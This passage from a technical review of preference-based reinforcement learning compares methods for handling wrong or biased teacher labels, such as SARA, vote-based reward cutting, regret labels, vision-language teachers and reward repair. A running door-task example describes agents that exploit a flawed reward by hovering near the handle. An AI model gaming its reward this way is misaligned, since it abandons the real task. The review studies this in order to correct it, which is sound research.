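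SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), sorts clips into a preferred set and a non-preferred set instead of fitting individual comparisons. The winner of each labelled pair goes into the preferred set and the loser into the non-preferred set. If the label is a tie, both clips go into both sets.

One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second network summarises a group of clips in the same way. During training, SARA divides each set at random into two groups. It pulls the summaries of the two preferred groups together, does the same for the non-preferred groups, and pushes the two kinds apart. New groups in every pass make it harder to memorise a particular clip. After training, SARA summarises the whole preferred set as $z_p^*$ and calculates the reward at step $t$ as

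$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

where $z_t$ represents the agent's behaviour up to that step. The reward is high when this behaviour resembles the preferred set.

Rajaram and colleagues used fixed datasets with 100 to 500 labelled pairs and reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The next table shows normalised scores averaged over six locomotion and kitchen tasks, with eight runs per task. Preference Transformer is a reward model trained on pairs in the usual way. The filtered version drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total.

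| Wrong labels added | Preference Transformer | With a filter | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 71 |

SARA was hardly better on the original labels, but its score barely fell when 20% of them were reversed. Grouping the clips seems to matter. When Rajaram and colleagues compared individual clips instead and then trained an ordinary reward model, the score on one walking dataset with 20% of labels wrong fell from 76 to 57. On datasets with many expert clips, the two versions did about equally well.

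They also looked at clips that people had preferred despite a low true reward, and found that many lay far from $z_p^*$, so SARA had in effect treated them as outliers. This is useful if the labels are wrong, but a rare success can also be an outlier. If 95 preferred clips show hovering and five show an open door, the summary may describe mostly hovering, and opening the door may receive a lower reward than hovering beside it. Splitting the pairs also discards the information that people preferred the open door each time the two were compared.

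Rajaram and colleagues have not adapted SARA to labels that arrive during training, so their results provide little evidence of how an early bias would affect later behaviour. They also recommend ordinary reward models when the labels are good and the data contain many expert clips.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that, in two sets of human labels for a simulated hand holding a pen, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the ground-truth reward. Random errors alone would give an expected rate of at most 50%, so unless the excess is chance, people were probably judging by something other than the return. On these tasks, SARA and most of the methods it was compared with scored about the same.

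### Removing candidate rewards by vote

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, keep a collection of possible reward functions and remove those that contradict the labels. To keep a single wrong label from removing the correct reward, they collect labels in batches, usually of ten, and count how many labels each candidate agrees with. A candidate $\theta$ survives if its number of votes satisfies

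$$V(\theta) \ge \lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

where $N$ is the batch size and $\gamma$ is the share of errors the method should tolerate. With $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate needs eight votes. Xie and colleagues prove that the correct reward always survives if no batch contains more than this share of wrong labels. The errors need not be random.

The condition must hold in every batch, so it is stricter than a limit on the average error rate. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches would contain three or more errors, and the correct reward would be retained through ten batches only about 2% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.3$, 12% of batches would still exceed the limit. In the experiments, Xie and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels in each batch, apparently the same share every time. In the main tests, they set $\gamma$ to the true error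 rate, which is unknown for a real teacher.

The method did well under these conditions. The baseline in the next table learns its reward the way PEBBLE does, and both methods use the same planner to choose actions. The last column shows the planner's score with the true reward.

| Task | No errors: new method, baseline | 30% errors: new method, baseline | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 138, 143 | 111, 43 | 149 |
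| Walker | 459, 444 | 417, 277 | 473 |
| Humanoid standing up | 135, 107 | 107, 69 | 210 |

Choosing $\gamma$ too high seems safer than choosing it too low. On Walker with 20% errors, a tolerance of 30% had little effect on performance, while a tolerance of zero reduced it sharply. Xie and colleagues expect a higher tolerance to require more queries, because each batch removes fewer candidates.

A consistent bias could remain after the vote even when the guarantee holds. Suppose the teacher wrongly prefers hovering to pulling in one label of each batch of ten, and $\gamma$ is 0.2. A correct reward gets nine votes and stays, but a reward with the teacher's bias gets ten, so no batch will remove it. If three labels in a batch have this bias, the correct reward gets only seven votes and is permanently removed.

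The choice of queries can make this worse. In practice, the method keeps 16 reward networks and sends a pair to the teacher only if at least five of them disagree with the others. As with disagreement sampling, this leaves a bias that all the networks share uncorrected.

### Which faults the experiments covered

The table sets each method against random errors, forced choices between nearly equal clips, and consistent bias.

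| Method | Random errors | Forced choices | Consistent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Large gains at 20%; failure at 40–45% | Mixed results with guesses and with errors on similar clips | Often worse than no filter when errors depend on the clips; no test of early bias |
| Label smoothing | Little or no help at 10% and 30% | No separate test | No test |
| STAR | No controlled test | Error-free labels on close pairs only | No test |
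| SARA | Stable up to 20% on fixed data; weaker at 40% | No separate test | No controlled test |
| Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting | Gains at 10–30%, with the error rate known | No test | No test; the guarantee covers a limited number of errors per batch |

Some of the evidence on how RIME handles forced choices comes from the S-EPOA experiments, where the teacher guessed when the choice was close. The other methods should each respond differently to such guesses. STAR would limit the false gap from a single guess to 2.94. SARA would put similar clips in both sets, where they might largely cancel out. In batch cutting, a good reward would fail to match about half of the guessed labels. Four guesses in a batch of ten would therefore use up a 20% error allowance on average, even if the teacher made no real mistakes.

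## Changing what the label measures

When the Oracle ranks hovering at the handle above a clumsy pull on the door, it has added up the rewards correctly, but the quantity it compares is the problem. Methods for handling wrong labels treat each one as a mistake to detect or outvote, so several researchers instead change what the Oracle compares or limit how much the labels can influence the agent.

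### Return against regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of rewards over a segment its partial return. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment with $H$ steps is

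$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_H)\right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the best possible policy would collect from state $s$ onward. A segment of perfect choices has zero regret, and every mistake increases the regret. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same except that negative regret replaces return.

In one of their examples, a vehicle on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. Two segments, each two moves long, both have a return of −2. In the first, both moves lead towards the goal, so the regret is 0. In the second, both moves are mistakes and each takes a further move to undo, so the regret is 4.

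Return and regret can also give opposite preferences. In an invented example, the vehicle starts six moves from a goal worth 50 points, and a coin worth 1 point lies two moves in the opposite direction. The best total from the start is 44.

| Segment | Return | Best total from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | 46 | 0 |
| Two moves back to the coin | −1 | 42 | 3 |

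A teacher who judges by return prefers the coin 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the approach to the goal 95% of the time.

Labeling segments by regret could reverse the misaligned label on the door task in the same way. Suppose both segments start where a capable policy would need 20 steps to open the door, earning 5 points per step until it opens and 10 per step afterwards. Hovering for 10 steps earns 18 points but delays success by 10 steps, which loses 100 points, so its regret is 82. If the clumsy pull leaves the door 15 steps from open, its regret is 62. The pull has lower regret than hovering whenever it leaves the door fewer than 19 steps from open.

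This standard also has drawbacks. A scripted teacher needs $V^*$, which usually requires an agent already trained to do the task. A human teacher has to recognise good behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be harder for people with less expertise. Regret also scores a segment as if a capable policy took over when it ends, so it may favour a position from which an expert could open the door but the current agent could not. Because regret measures only the quality of decisions, a clip of a perfect approach to the handle scores the same as a clip of an arm resting beside an open door.

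In a grid world, the 2022 study found that regret predicted people's choices better than return did, and that rewards learned under the regret model led to better policies. Yet most methods assume return and still work with human labels. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people answer by regret, the reward model learns how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state, so the best action earns 0 and every other action earns less. An agent that maximises this reward ends up with the same best policies as under the true reward, and it can find them easily because the reward at each step is highest for the best action.

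This holds exactly only if the reward is learned perfectly. If the model assigns slightly more than 0 to the best action in some state, the agent may collect more reward by repeatedly returning to that state. On the door task, a small excess reward for hovering would have this effect.

### Teaching people which standard to use

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to base their preferences on either return or regret. Participants learned the rules and scoring of a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of paths. The researchers compared each group they tried to influence with a control group.

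| Change | Aiming for return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity beside each path | Labels closer to return; better learned rewards | Labels closer to regret; better learned rewards |
| Train people to calculate it | Labels closer to return; worse learned rewards | Labels closer to regret; better learned rewards |
| Train on one game, ask about another | Labels closer to return; better learned rewards | No clear change in labels; better learned rewards |
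| Reword the question | Labels slightly closer to return; better learned rewards | No significant change in labels; better learned rewards |

The test of the first change had about 40 people per group, while the tests of the others had only 9 or 10. The first change also requires the true reward, so its test shows only that people can follow either standard when they have the numbers.

After people were trained to label by return, their labels matched the formula that the reward model assumed, but the rewards learned from those labels were worse than those learned from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because labels based on return do not always determine the reward.

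Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a second game, probably because the calculation tired them out. There was also less to gain, since untrained people's preferences in the second game already matched regret more closely than the other group's preferences matched return after training.

The easiest change is to reword the question. The researchers asked which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret, and which had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on return. In a version of the game with random teleports, they also asked which path people would prefer to start with. They meant this third wording to encourage a different standard, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

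These participants knew the scoring and could see the whole map, but someone who watches two failed attempts at a door may not know the best next move.

### Recording which policy produced a segment

A good action can lead to a bad outcome if an unskilled policy chooses the actions that follow. For example, an early agent may grip a door handle correctly and then let go, while a later agent grips it the same way and opens the door. A learner that assumes both attempts came from the best policy will attribute the difference to chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning, stores each segment with the policy that produced it.

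They define the negative regret of an action as $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the expected return if the original policy $\pi$ continues after the action. They then rewrite it as

$$\alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\bar D$ adds up the differences between the two policies over the rest of the attempt, and $\alpha$ is a constant. During training, the policy being learned replaces $\pi^*$, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the sums of this score over the two segments. Training therefore makes the winning segment's actions more likely and moves the policy being learned towards the policy that produced that segment and away from the one that produced the losing segment. This method needs no separate reward model. To save computation, Cho and colleagues compare the policies only over the next few steps of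 the same segment.

The method helped most on mixed data. On Bin Picking, with data from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time and one comparison per segment, it reached 84% success, compared with 18% for a similar method without policy labels and 48% for one that learned a reward first. On Door Open, it reached 34%, compared with 19% without policy labels and 44% for the method that learned a reward first. The policy labels helped there too, but did not make up for the low success that accompanied high returns.

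A replay buffer contains clips from many versions of the agent, and recording which version produced each clip is easy. When they didn't have that record, Cho and colleagues assumed that the policy behind each clip always took the actions observed in it. This worked nearly as well as having the record when all the data came from policies of similar skill, but much worse when skill varied. When the agent learned from scratch and collected its own clips, the full method did about as well as PEBBLE on five tasks, though it was sensitive to which pairs the teacher compared.

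The source of the labels is still a problem. Cho and colleagues estimated regret with a critic trained alongside a policy that always succeeded. Recording the policy helps the learner interpret an outcome, but it does not correct a teacher's preference for hovering.

### Adding the teacher's reason

A label also leaves open which feature decided the choice, such as the size or the colour of a box. To settle this, Hwang and colleagues ask the teacher for a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the clip, the reason and the task description into lists of numbers $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\theta$. The clip's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

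$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The main loss fits the teacher's choice using only the reward from $\phi_\parallel$. A second term penalises any difference between the two clips in the reward from $\phi_\perp$. A looser version allows such differences as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the preference than they do. Colour can still affect the representation of a clip, but it should no longer explain the choice.

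Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on two tasks with two cubes, then tested them with the colours swapped. On the picking task, accuracy was 60% without reasons for the preferences and 82% with them. With camera images as input, accuracy was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. Because 17% is far below chance, the model trained without reasons seems to have mostly learned to follow colour. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs produced 78% accuracy on the version without images, and varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy to 87%.

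Programs generated all these reasons. In a Meta-World test, the program drew each reason from the parts of the hand-written reward, favouring those in which the winner had the largest lead. On the door task, such a program would often give the gripper's closeness to the handle as the reason hovering won. That reason is accurate, but training on it would tie the reward even more firmly to closeness. ReCouPLe therefore addresses coincidental features but not a teacher that judges by the wrong standard. The reasons would at least make labels based on closeness easy to find, so an engineer could drop them once the agent reaches the handle reliably.

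### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can judge two pictures against a goal such as "open the door" without a hand-written reward. But its answers may be poor. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested two small open models on 100 images per task from expert attempts, using every pair in both orders. On Meta-World, the first model was right 59% of the time for pressing a button, 55% for opening a window, 49% for opening a door and 48% for opening a drawer. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. The second model did better on three kitchen tasks, scoring 60% to 75%.

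On the door task, the first model chose the second image in 89% of its answers. Since each pair appeared in both orders, this was a position bias. Showing the model each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would remove many of these labels. Larger or newer models may make fewer such errors, but clips from early training could be harder to judge than these expert attempts.

The test also used a better standard than the dense return. The correct answer was the image in which the object was closer to its goal, and the gripper's distance from the object only broke ties. By this rule, a clumsy pull that moves the door always beats hovering. Müller and Kudenko point out that a judge who values a firm grip could give the opposite answer.

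Two related methods use a weaker model to answer most queries and send the doubtful ones to a better teacher. The first is PrefVLM, which Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preference VLM*. Its weaker model scores how closely each image in a segment matches a description, and labels the segment with the higher total score as preferred. RIME's filter then accepts or reverses the labels in clear cases, and the better teacher answers a sample of the rest. Those answers train the reward model and adapt the weaker model to the task.

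On five manipulation tasks, including Door Open, PrefVLM with 1,000 labels from the better teacher matched PEBBLE with 2,000. When PrefVLM's vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, 500 labels were enough.

The second method, ROVED, comes from the same group. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues report that ROVED needed half as many of these labels as PEBBLE on most of eight tasks and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. After adaptation to a related task, the saving was 75% to 90%, with as few as 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. These counts appear to exclude the labels used on the earlier task. ROVED also halved the number of queries to Gemini 1.5 Pro when that large model was the better teacher.

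In both studies, the cheap labels did not work on their own. In the PrefVLM study, filtering them without any human answers made the errors worse, because the reward model used for filtering had been trained on the same bad labels.

Both methods also train the adapted model to predict which action connects two successive images. Without this training, success rose at first and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues think this happened because the human labels came from clips of a poor early policy, so the adapted model did not work well on the better behaviour that followed. This is some of the more direct evidence that early labels can fit later behaviour badly, even though the labels may have been correct.

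ROVED depends heavily on early labels. It collects 250 from the better teacher after only 6,000 steps, or 12 attempts at the door, when nearly every clip shows a failure. If those labels favour hovering, the weaker teacher and the reward model can both learn that preference. The filter will then treat the pair of clips as certain and never send it to the better teacher again.

### Keeping success as the objective

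If a program can test for success, the agent can train on that test and use preferences only as guidance. Müller and Kudenko do this with potential-based shaping, a technique from the 1990s. A potential $\Phi(s)$ estimates how promising a state is, and the agent receives credit for changes in it:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The success reward $R$ is 1 at each step where the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise. The potential $\Phi$ comes from a preference model trained on pairs of single images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 0.9. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted credits add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting state, not on the policy, so wrong labels cannot change which policies are best.

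With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that moves from a potential of 0.1 to a hovering position at 0.8 receives a reward of about 0.69. It then loses 0.008 for each further step of hovering, whereas an ordinary learned reward would keep giving it 0.8 per step. If the preference model wrongly gives a partly open door a potential of only 0.6, the arm loses about 0.21 on the first pull, but it gains more than that from a single step with the door at its target.

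Müller and Kudenko tested how much label accuracy matters by replacing the vision-language model with a scripted teacher on the door task. They set the teacher's accuracy at levels from 0% to 100% by reversing its answers at random, and trained 20 agents at each level.

- At 60% accuracy and above, agents learned faster than those with the success reward alone.
- Below 50%, agents tended to do worse than those agents early in training, because the potential led them away from the goal.
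- Even with every label wrong, agents still learned to open the door and eventually did better than those with the success reward alone.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong guidance still made exploration more efficient. The agents given only the success reward were also easy to beat, because many of their runs on these tasks never reach the goal.

The result at 0% is especially relevant because those labels had a consistent bias rather than random errors. A preference for hovering would probably do less damage, since it at least brings the arm to the door. But the guarantee only concerns which policy is best. It doesn't ensure that the agent finds that policy, and a misleading potential can still delay the agent's first success for a long time.

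Shaping did only slightly better than the success reward alone when it used the vision-language model's own labels, which were no better than chance on the door task. On three other tasks, adding the learned reward directly to the success reward interfered with learning, but shaping did not.

Shaping requires a success test that runs at every step. This is easy in a simulator, but testing whether a real door is open may require a sensor. The test can still be much simpler than a full reward function, and the teacher then only has to provide the early guidance.

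### Correcting a reward instead of learning one

An engineer may have a reward that mostly works but pays too much for something like hovering. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Preference-Based Reward Repair first trains a policy on the hand-written reward. The teacher then compares whole episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as an older controller. After each batch of answers, the method updates its correction to the reward and trains the policy again.

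The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus two terms. One keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The other keeps it near zero on the preferred episode in each remaining pair, so training mostly lowers the reward of the rejected episode. Both terms fade over time in case the hand-written reward has other faults.

On the door task, a trained agent might hover for 500 steps at 1.8 points each and earn 900, while the reference policy fumbles but opens the door near the end and earns 700. The teacher would prefer the second episode, and the loss would favour closing the 200-point gap by lowering the reward for hovering by at least 0.4 per step.

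The researchers tested the method on four problems where agents exploit a flawed reward: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gardening game. It matched or beat every other method on all four, including Cao and colleagues' correction method, which uses the ordinary loss and selects uncertain pairs. After two updates, it was already ahead on three. It still performed well with a random reference policy. Each result is the average of three runs, and a program produced the labels from the true reward.

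This approach avoids two problems with early labels. The teacher sees how each attempt ended because the queries show whole episodes, and the first queries come from a trained policy instead of an aimless one. But the approach needs an initial reward good enough to train on, a reference policy and enough computing power to retrain the agent after each batch. It also needs a teacher who can judge complete episodes, which may be easy for a door task but is much harder for insulin dosing, where one episode lasts 5,760 steps.
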